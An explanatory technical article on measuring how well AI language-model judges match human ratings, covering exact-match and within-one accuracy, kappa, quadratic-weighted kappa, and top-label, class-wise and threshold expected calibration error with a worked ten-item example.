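# Expected calibration error and Brier scores for AI judges compared with human ratings

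## What does it mean for a judge to be calibrated against human ratings?

In language model testing, a judge is a language model that rates a text on a fixed scale. A developer gives it a question, an answer and a set of criteria, and it returns a number, usually from 1 to 5. Judges now grade summaries, chatbot replies, legal reasoning and medical advice, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes them as the default method for evaluating open-ended model behaviour.

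An AI judge's grades are useful only if they can stand in for the grades people would have given. Researchers therefore collect human ratings for a sample of texts and compare them with the judge's ratings. Part of this comparison is checking whether the judge is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it attaches to its ratings match how often people give those ratings.

Researchers mostly measure a judge's calibration with two metrics from the study of forecasts and classifiers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed values over groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the squared distance between a predicted distribution and the outcome, averaged over items, and lower is better. Both suit events that either happen or do not, such as rain tomorrow, but errors in grades vary in size. If people give a 4, a judge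 that answers 5 is closer than one that answers 1. Researchers have adapted the metrics in several ways, so each name now refers to several different quantities.

### The judge and the human oracle

A graded rating is a rating on an ordered scale with K steps. The scale gives only the order of the ratings. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 1 to 2.

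The human oracle is the human rating, from one person or several, that researchers treat as the correct answer. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that raters agree, or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and then take the human verdict as ground truth. Some papers instead use "oracle" to mean a stronger model. For example, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use GPT-5 as the oracle in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

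People could in principle grade everything themselves, but the cost grows with every new model, prompt and use case, as Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantiles, Not Points*. Trusting the judge without any human ratings also fails, because the judge's errors distort the scores. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones. It passes 60 percent of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and 84 percent from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 24, making the first model look better than it is and the second look worse, and nobody can detect this from its verdicts alone.

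Adding more judges does not solve the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is full agreement), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations are probably weak partly because the humans hardly agreed, which makes their average an unreliable benchmark. Even so, the judges' agreement with one another was clearly not evidence that they agreed with people.

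How lenient a judge looks depends on which clinician it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), human raters' acceptance rates ranged from 52 to 70 percent, and all four judges accepted more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did on the same 50 items.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a far larger effect of this kind. Three experts and five crowdworkers each rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. As the model grew 64-fold, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never got above about 0.05. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the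 other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. These results come from one data set and one family of models, and they measure correlation rather than calibration. But any metric computed from human ratings can change when the raters change, so a claim that a judge is calibrated against human ratings is incomplete until it names the raters.

### What a judge outputs

A judge's simplest output is a point score, a single rating. With the usual randomness in text generation, a score from one run is a draw from a distribution that the reader doesn't see, so it is less reliable than it looks. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate the same responses ten times each with that randomness left on. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some did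 so only 40 to 50 percent of the time.

The second kind of output is this rating distribution, the probabilities a judge gives to the K ratings. There are two ways to get it.

One is to read it from the model directly. Before a language model produces its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce. If the prompt asks for a single digit, the logits $z_1$ to $z_5$ of the tokens "1" to "5" give the probability of rating $k$. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, use the standard formula, which for five ratings is

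$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}+e^{z_5}}.$$

Dividing the five digits' probabilities by their total makes them sum to 1 and discards the probability the model gave to any other token. Narayanan found that the five digits always held at least 99.97 percent of the probability. This is worth checking for any new judge, because if the model would most likely have started with words such as "The summary is", the five rescaled numbers represent only a small part of its original probability.

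The other way to get probabilities is to run the judge many times and count how often it gives each rating. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use both methods in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* and explain when counting is better. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the rating, the token probabilities depend on that reasoning and lean towards whatever rating it supports. Sampling many lines of reasoning and counting the final ratings avoids this. However, counting takes more computation and gives coarser probabilities. With ten runs, every probability is a multiple of 0.1.

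Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of GPT-4o's token probabilities when it scored single texts. On a scale normalized to 0–1, the average standard deviation on one benchmark was 0.103 when the model gave a rating immediately and 0.039 when it reasoned first. The same model can therefore appear more or less certain depending on the prompt, so a calibration figure applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and method of reading the probabilities.

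A distribution can also be reduced to a single score, either its most likely rating or its expected rating. The expected rating is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, and usually falls between two steps of the scale. Wang and colleagues found that the expected rating predicted which response people preferred more accurately than the most likely rating did in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most likely rating produces many ties.

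The third kind of output is a point score with a confidence, which is the probability the judge assigns to that score being right. When the rating distribution is available, the confidence can be its largest probability, which is how *JEV-as-a-Judge* defines it. *ConfProBench* (2025) lists other sources, including consistency over repeated samples and asking the model. Asking is often the only option when a provider hides the token probabilities. The prompt in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) requests the better of two answers and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the same format works for a grade. The prompt's wording determines whether the reply is a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes one prompt that asks for a confidence from 1 to 5 and another that asks for a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration error can't be computed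 for the 1 to 5 replies until someone decides what probability each one stands for.

A judge's output limits which metrics can be computed. A point score includes no probability, so it can be used to measure agreement and error but not ECE over probabilities. Metrics that use the whole rating scale need a probability for each rating. A confidence of 0.7 in a rating of 5 is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the remaining 0.3 belongs on 4 or on 1, and these metrics treat the two cases differently.

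| Metric | What it compares | Least output it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | Share of items where the point score equals the oracle's rating | Point score |
| Within-one accuracy | Share of items where the two ratings differ by at most one step | Point score |
| Squared score error | Squared difference between judge's score and human rating, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Point score |
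| Top-label ECE | Confidence against how often the point score is right | Point score and confidence |
| Class-wise ECE | Each rating's probability against how often people give that rating | Rating distribution |
| Threshold ECE | Probability of a rating at or below each step against how often people rate that low | Rating distribution |
| Mean calibration error | Expected rating against the mean human rating of items scored alike | Rating distribution |
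| Brier score | The predicted distribution against the rating people gave | Rating distribution |
| Ranked probability score | The same, on cumulative probabilities, so that distant errors cost more | Rating distribution |

Two of these measures have cruder versions for judges that output less information. A point score can replace the expected rating in the mean calibration error. If the judge also reports its confidence in that score, a Brier score can be computed for whether the score is right.

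### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that if he is calibrated, the things he calls 70 percent likely should happen 70 percent of the time (Tetlock, 2015). The same definition applies to a judge. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 4 for each of a hundred summaries. The judge is calibrated on that group if people rated seventy of them 4.

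Accuracy is how often the judge's rating matches the human rating. If people gave a reply a 4 and the judge also gave it a 4, the judge was right on that item. In the example above, the judge's point score is right 70 times in 100. If its confidence had been 0.4 and it had been right 40 times in 100, it would have been just as well calibrated but much less accurate.

Discrimination is the ability to tell good items from bad. Suppose people gave every poor essay a 1 and every good one a 5, while a judge gave the poor ones a 3 and the good ones a 4. The judge would have separated the essays perfectly but matched none of the human ratings. A judge that gave every text the same distribution over scores, set to match the overall share of each score in the human ratings, would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between two texts.

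Weather forecasters have kept these properties apart for decades. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists accuracy, reliability (its word for calibration) and discrimination as separate attributes of a forecast. Work on AI judges is less consistent. When Anthropic announced Bloom, its tool for generating behavioural tests of AI models, it asked how "well-calibrated" the tool's judge was against human judgment. Staff labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86. That is a good result, but a Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the items. A judge that scored every transcript exactly two points above the human score would have a perfect correlation of 1. But it would inflate Bloom's headline figure, the share of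 transcripts scoring at least 7 out of 10, because every transcript that people scored 5 or 6 would count towards it. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.1 agreed with people especially well at the extremes of the scale, which is some reassurance about a cut-off and is closer to the question it had asked.

Many papers also use "calibration" to mean a correction fitted on human-rated items and then applied to a judge's outputs, for which "recalibration" is the clearer word. Subasic and colleagues tested seventeen such corrections, and fourteen significantly improved on the raw judge. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. The corrections moved the scores closer to the human scale but did not make the judges better at identifying the best text.

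### A ten-item data set

The invented data set below illustrates the definitions with numbers small enough to check by hand. It has ten texts, five in group A and five in group B, each with one human rating. The judge gives the same rating distribution to every text within a group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rating 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of rating 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of rating 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
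| Probability of rating 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of rating 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Point score | 5 | 2 |
| Confidence | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected rating | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Human ratings of the five texts | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 |

The point score is the most likely rating, and the confidence is that rating's probability. The expected rating for group A is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.6, and for group B it is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.2.

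The five human ratings in each row are for five different texts, not five opinions of one text. The spread from 3 to 5 in group A therefore reflects differences between texts to which the judge gave identical distributions. The example also has similar predictions already grouped together, whereas in real data almost every text gets a slightly different distribution. Ten items are far too few to measure an actual judge's calibration.

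## When does a judge's score count as accurate?

If people give a text a 5 and the judge gives it a 4, some of the accuracy measures researchers use count the judge's score as wrong, while others count it as nearly right. The same ratings can therefore look mediocre on one measure and excellent on another.

### Exact matches, near misses and distance

Exact-match accuracy counts only identical ratings, while within-one accuracy also accepts a difference of one step. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference in steps, and closeness turns that error into a score from 0 to 1. If $j_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, $h_i$ is the human rating and there are $n$ items, then

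$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|j_i-h_i|, \qquad \text{closeness} = 1-\frac{\text{MAE}}{K-1}.$$

The divisor $K-1$ is the largest possible error, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the ten-item data set, the judge gave every text in group A a 5 and every text in group B a 2. Its errors were 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 in group A and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 in group B. The last column below shows the results for a judge that gives every text a 3 without reading it.

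| Measure | The judge | Always answering 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Closeness | 0.85 | 0.725 |

The useless judge always answers 3, so within-one accuracy counts it as correct on every text that people rated 2, 3 or 4. This gives it a score of 0.7, which is the baseline for the real judge's 0.9. Closeness is lenient for a similar reason. An answer of 3 is never more than two steps from the human rating, so a judge that always gives it can't score below 0.5 on any data set.

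In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) relied on a tolerance of this kind. They built Prophet Arena, a benchmark on which language models forecast real events, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria. People then graded the reasoning for 170 events with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's grades. The mean absolute difference between the human and judge grades was 0.37 to 0.44, depending on the criterion, and over 94 percent of the human grades were within one point of the judge's.

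That probably reflects some real agreement, but the paper doesn't report how well a constant answer would have scored, and it could have scored well. The judge's average grades for the different forecasting models ranged from 2.14 to 4.14. If most human grades also fell between 2 and 4, always answering 3 would have come within one point of most of them. The exact-match rate would be a harder test. If all the grades were whole numbers, the reported means and variances imply a rate of roughly 60 percent.

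Judges sometimes match human labels less often than a constant prediction does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared seven judge set-ups on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies with human ratings. A constant prediction matched the human label 60.0 percent of the time. Only one set-up did better, at 63.1 percent, and the rest ranged from 39.2 to 55.3 percent. On another data set, of answers to questions from Reddit, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1 percent, and no judge differed significantly from it.

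Exact matching also needs a whole-number reference score, and the average of several human ratings often isn't a whole number. In the same study, nearly half of the human averages for one set of learner essays fell exactly halfway between two levels. The study rounded these up, which made one judge look 0.46 levels too harsh on average. Rounding them down would have made its average error almost zero.

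### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa builds a baseline into the measure. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the usual formula,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of exact matches and $P_e$ is the share to expect if the two raters used each rating as often as they do now, but without regard to the text. In the ten-item data set the judge answers 5 half the time and people do so 20 percent of the time. The judge answers 2 the other half of the time, and people do so 30 percent of the time. So $P_e$ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and kappa is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. The judge that always answers 3 gets exactly 0.

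This correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares the two measures for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and finds that exact match is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge by kappa had 84.9 percent exact matches and a kappa of 0.511, which together imply that chance alone would have produced about 69 percent agreement. The same judge's gap was only 6 points on a different benchmark, so a figure such as "85 percent agreement" is hard to interpret without the chance level.

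Plain kappa treats all misses alike. Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) gives near misses partial credit by penalising the square of the distance:

$$\text{QWK} = 1-\frac{\text{mean of }(j-h)^2\text{ over the actual pairs}}{\text{mean of }(j-h)^2\text{ over all pairings of judge scores with human ratings}}.$$

For the ten items, the mean squared difference is 0.8. Pairing every judge score with every human rating gives a mean squared difference of 4.1, so QWK is 1 − 0.8/4.1 = 0.80. A judge that always answers 3 again gets 0, because its mean squared difference is the same under both pairings. QWK is useful for judges that make mostly small errors. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level score matched the combined label of five experts on 66.7 percent of 135 items. It was within one level on 98.5 percent, and its QWK was 0.84. The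 QWK is better evidence of agreement with the experts than the 98.5 percent, because a judge that always gave the same score couldn't have achieved it.

When nearly all the ratings are the same, expected disagreement is tiny, and a few small errors can bring chance-corrected kappa close to zero. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on student research proposals, therefore reports quadratic-weighted agreement without the chance correction. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one accuracy alongside QWK because both its human and its machine scores cluster around their averages. But a constant answer does best on the uncorrected measures when scores are clustered. On the ten items, uncorrected quadratic agreement is 0.95 for the judge and 0.89 for the constant answer. A simpler fix is to report the constant answer's score beside the judge's.

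### What correlation and kappa miss

A rank correlation such as Spearman's runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and for the ten items it is 0.85. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 even though none of the scores match.

QWK does fall to 0.71 in this example, but a reader can't tell from that number alone whether the judge's errors are a steady shift, which is easy to correct, or scattered, which is harder to correct. On longer scales, a shift barely lowers QWK. If human ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale and the judge is always one point too high, QWK is 0.93 with no exact matches.

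Such shifts are common. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points above it. A shift could change the models' ranking only if it differed between them. The difference here wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't rule out a real one.

Comparing the judge's average score with the human average shows whether the judge scores too high or too low overall, but not how well it matches people on individual items. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports averages of 1.667 for a judge and 1.632 for people on a scale from 0 to 2, and describes the two as closely aligned. Yet the weighted kappa, which measures agreement item by item and here penalizes disagreements in proportion to their size, was only 0.400. The averages were close because the judge's overly high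 and overly low scores largely cancelled out.

Correlations and kappas also depend on how much the texts differ. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge and the human experts both gave the advice nearly top marks for being actionable. Those marks varied so little that there was hardly any ranking to compare, and the rank correlation on that criterion was not significant.

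*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which, like QWK, falls both when scores are out of order and when they are shifted. The average judge was almost equally close to the average person on sentence similarity (0.898) and summary quality (0.900), but the ICC was 0.905 for similarity and 0.582 for summaries. Errors of the same size matter more when the texts are close in quality, and the closeness measure doesn't account for this.

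### Are the steps equal?

MAE, closeness and QWK do arithmetic on ratings, so they treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues object in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) that an ordinal scale doesn't justify this. They follow the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens's 1946 account of measurement scales. For example, reviewers who grade papers from "strong reject" to "strong accept" may see a larger difference between "undecided" and "weak accept" than between "accept" and "strong accept".

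Amigó and colleagues require that a measure use only the order of the ratings, so its value should stay the same if someone relabels the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as, say, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10. They also require that the score always improve when a prediction moves closer to the true rating. Each of the common measures meets only one of these requirements.

| Measure | Value on the ten items | Assumes step sizes? | Always rewards a closer answer? |
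|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.5 | No | No |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.9 | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.33 | No | No |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.85 | No | No |
| Closeness (or MAE) | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

Their alternative takes distances from the data. Two ratings are far apart if many items lie between them and close if few do. When the judge answers $a$ and the human rating is $b$, the item earns

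$$-\log_2\frac{n_a/2+m}{N},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of items that people rated $a$, $m$ is the number they gave ratings from the next step after $a$ up to and including $b$, and $N$ is the total. The final score is the judge's sum divided by the sum a perfect judge would earn. On the ten items it comes to 0.70, against 0.53 for always answering 3.

This measure passes both tests, but its penalty for the same error varies with the data set. In the paper's example, "weak accept" and "weak reject" have a closeness of 0.23 where most reviewers choose middling grades and 4.38 where most take a clear stance. This makes the measure awkward for comparing a judge's performance across data sets.

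The practical reply to the objection is that anyone who reports an average rating has already assumed equal steps, and that we can check whether a conclusion depends on this assumption. In the ten-item example, the judge has a lower total error than the constant answer, 6 steps compared with 11. If the other steps stay equal, the step from 4 to 5 would have to be more than six times as large as each of them for the constant answer to have the lower error. Nobody is likely to believe that about a quality scale, so the objection does not affect this result. The objection is more serious when two judges have nearly the same error, because a modest change in spacing could then reverse their order.

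### Which scale, and which score from the distribution?

The range of the scale also affects agreement. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average model score with the average human score.

| Scale | ICC | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.889 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.885 |

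The authors favour the 0–5 scale, but the differences are small and the best scale varied with the task: 0–10 gave the highest ICC on MT-Bench, and 0–100 gave the highest on sentence similarity. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of steps. The choice of judge mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC of individual models with the human average ranged from 0.596 to 0.816.

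When a judge assigns a probability to each possible rating, its accuracy also depends on whether it reports the most likely rating (the mode) or the expected rating (the mean). The mean was more accurate in 92 of Wang and colleagues' 120 comparisons, largely because it broke ties. When the task was to pick the response people preferred, a tie earned half credit. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, switching from the mode to the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84 to 88 percent. The mode had tied on 17 percent of the pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72 percent of those. Half credit gave the mode only 50 percent on the same pairs, so breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the four-point gain.

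Which score best matches a human grade depends on how the match is measured. If the distribution is right, the mode gives the most exact matches, the median gives the smallest absolute error and the mean gives the smallest squared error. For the ten items, replacing the scores 5 and 2 with the expected ratings 4.6 and 2.2 lowers the mean squared error from 0.80 to 0.58. But it raises the mean absolute error from 0.60 to 0.62 and leaves no exact matches unless someone rounds the scores back to 5 and 2.

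The evidence from real grades is mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted rating. For one, the rounded mean matched human labels significantly more often than the mode on four data sets and less often on none. For the other, it was better on two and worse on two. The questions put to the classifiers also differed slightly between the two methods, so the comparison wasn't purely between mean and mode.

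### Scoring a text and choosing between two

Some judges seem better at comparing texts than at grading them. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 responses from the public Arena sample that accompanies Landesberg and Narayan's work. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the oracle was again GPT-5 rather than people. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.390. The judge gave 61 percent of the responses exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing the oracle's average score every time would have produced a slightly smaller squared error than the judge's raw scores did. Yet when the judge scored two responses differently, its ranking matched the oracle's 73.6 percent of the time.

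Sood concludes that such judges are more useful for comparing than for measuring, but the contrast between 0.390 and 73.6 percent exaggerates the difference. The 73.6 percent leaves out pairs on which the judge tied, and counting them at half credit lowers the figure to 64.1 percent. A correlation of 0.39 between normally distributed scores would imply the right order in about 63 percent of pairs. The correlation and the tie-adjusted percentage therefore describe much the same amount of agreement, but on scales with different baselines, since guessing gives a correlation of 0 and gets half of all pairs right.

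The judge looks better in a smaller comparison of responses to the same prompt, where it put 22 of 26 untied pairs in the right order. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a response from a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right. The judge could recognise a bad answer, but there is little evidence here that it could choose between two decent ones.

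### How well do people agree with each other?

No accuracy figure has a fixed pass mark, because how much people disagree with each other varies widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the average for sixteen experts was 0.158. A judge that correlated at 0.6 with people would be poor in the first study, but the same result would be hard to interpret in the second because the experts agreed so little with each other.

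The usual solution is to compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, but many of these comparisons are unfair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people and a judge which of two arguments was better. The judge agreed with the human majority 72.0 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0 percent of the time. This comparison favors the judge because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's vote and therefore easier to agree with.

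Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of questions. A fourth, equally accurate rater agrees with the majority of the three on 74 percent, and so appears six points better than the three people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also includes a fairer test, which removes one person from the pool and compares that person with the judge on the same items.

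*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that scoring judges and people against different kinds of target can reverse a conclusion. It revisits published judge evaluations on three benchmarks, some of which had suggested that judges outperform people on contested items. When people were scored against the same kind of target as the judge, they did better overall on all three benchmarks.

In a like-for-like comparison, the best judges can agree with a person about as well as another person does. Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with three annotators on 1,994 answers, measuring each judge's kappa with one annotator at a time. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, and the best judges reached about 0.81. Agreement was relatively easy on this task because every rater saw a reference answer and chose from only three grades.

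Rao and Callison-Burch got less consistent results on broader tasks. Their human baseline scored each rater against the average of the others. Every judge fell below that baseline on learner essays, whole dialogues and one set of chat replies, but every judge beat it on the Reddit questions. The Reddit result is weak evidence of skill, because knowing only who wrote the answer also beat the baseline.

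AI judges usually agree with each other more than they agree with people, and more than people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which uses yes-or-no verdicts on software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6 percent of criteria, a judge and a person on 89.9 percent, and two judge verdicts on 94.1 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven of their graded data sets. On the learner essays, the average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels.

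Part of the reason was that the AI judges all gave few high grades. Human raters put 36.3 percent of their essay ratings in the top two levels, but none of the five AI judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2 percent there.

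## How is expected calibration error computed for graded ratings?

Accuracy measures don't account for how confident the judge was. In the ten-item data set, the judge gave its ratings of 5 a confidence of 0.7 and its ratings of 2 a confidence of 0.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares such probabilities with the human ratings. The versions for graded ratings all build on the ECE formula for yes-or-no events.

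### The formula for yes-or-no events

A single item can't show whether a probability was right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of two items that each get a probability of 0.7. If the event happens for only one of them, the errors are 0.3 and 0.7, and no outcome could have made either error zero.

ECE therefore compares groups:

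1. Put items with similar predicted probabilities in the same group.
2. For each group, find the average predicted probability and the share of items for which the event happened.
3. Take the difference between the two, ignoring its sign.
4. Average these gaps, giving each group a weight in proportion to its size.

With $G$ groups, $n_g$ items in group $g$ and $n$ items in total, the formula is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_g-\bar y_g\bigr|,$$

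where $\bar p_g$ is the group's average predicted probability and $\bar y_g$ is the observed share.

Suppose a text passes if it gets a 4 or a 5. In the ten-item data set, the judge gives each text in group A a 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 probability of passing, and people passed four of the five, or 0.8. The judge gives the texts in group B no chance of passing, and people passed none of them. Each group holds half the texts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

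With real data, researchers sort the probabilities into bins, often ten, and the choice of bins can change the result.

A yes-or-no event has only one probability to check, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". A rating from 1 to 5 has five probabilities, so researchers must choose which to check and how to combine the results. Lane's review covers 82 calibration metrics, so readers learn little from a reported ECE unless they know which version was used. Four versions matter most for graded ratings.

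### Top-label ECE

Top-label ECE uses only the rating the judge chose, and treats the judge's confidence as the predicted probability that the rating is correct. According to Lane, this is the most common form of calibration.

In group A the confidence is 0.7 and the point score matches two of the five human ratings, so the gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. In group B the confidence is 0.6 and the score matches three of five, so the gap is 0. The top-label ECE is 0.15, all from overconfidence in the 5s.

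Top-label ECE also pools different ratings that have the same confidence. Suppose a judge gives a hundred texts a 5 and another hundred a 2, always with a confidence of 0.7. If 50 of the 5s and 90 of the 2s are right, the judge is right 140 times in 200, or 70 percent, so its top-label ECE is 0. But half of its 5s are wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the judge to pick out excellent texts.

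### Class-wise ECE

Class-wise ECE avoids this by measuring calibration error separately for each of the five ratings and averaging the results. For example, when the judge's probability for a 5 was 0.7, it compares 0.7 with how often people gave a 5.

| Rating | Group A: predicted | Group A: observed | Group B: predicted | Group B: observed | ECE for this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
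| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The average of the last column is 0.08. It can't be compared directly with the top-label figure of 0.15 because the two measures have different maximums. Top-label ECE can reach 1, but class-wise ECE on a five-step scale can't exceed 0.4, because even a judge that is certain of a 5 when people always give a 1 has a gap of 1 on only two of the five ratings. With K steps the maximum is 2/K, so on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 steps, it is only about 0.18. A longer scale can therefore make a judge look better calibrated even if its judgment hasn't improved.

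Class-wise ECE also ignores the order of the ratings. If the judge puts too much probability on 4 and too little on another rating, the error is the same whether that other rating is 3 or 1.

### Threshold ECE

Threshold ECE brings the order back by asking about cut-offs. For each step $t$ below the top of the scale, it compares the judge's probability of a rating at or below $t$ with how often people rated that low. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give the property behind it, threshold calibration, as

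$$P\bigl(Y\le t \mid F(t)\bigr)=F(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, here the human rating, and $F(t)$ is the predicted probability that it will be $t$ or lower. Among all the texts to which the judge gives a 30 percent chance of a 4 or lower, people should rate 30 percent at 4 or lower.

| Rating at or below | Group A: predicted | Group A: observed | Group B: predicted | Group B: observed | ECE for this threshold |
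|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

The average gap is 0.075. There is no row for 5 because every rating is at or below 5, so its gap is always zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.06 without any improvement in calibration.

A second example shows what the thresholds add. A judge gives each of ten texts a 0.7 chance of a 5 and a 0.3 chance of a 4. People give seven of the texts a 5. They give the remaining three a 3 in one version of the example and a 1 in the other.

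| Human ratings | Top-label ECE | Class-wise ECE | Threshold ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 5s and three 3s | 0 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| Seven 5s and three 1s | 0 | 0.12 | 0.225 |

Top-label ECE is zero in both cases because its calculation leaves out the remaining 0.3. Class-wise ECE detects the error but not how far the rating was off. Only threshold ECE distinguishes a judge that mistook mediocre texts for good ones from one that mistook terrible texts for good ones.

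The average over thresholds gives every step of the scale the same weight, so, like mean absolute error, it assumes the steps are equal. When a project has a real pass mark, the ECE at that one threshold is more useful than the average. For the ten items, a pass mark of 4 corresponds to the row for 3, where the ECE is 0.05, the same as in the earlier pass-or-fail calculation.

### Mean calibration error

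People who use judges often want only an average score for each system. They then need the judge's expected ratings to match average human ratings, even if the individual probabilities are inaccurate.

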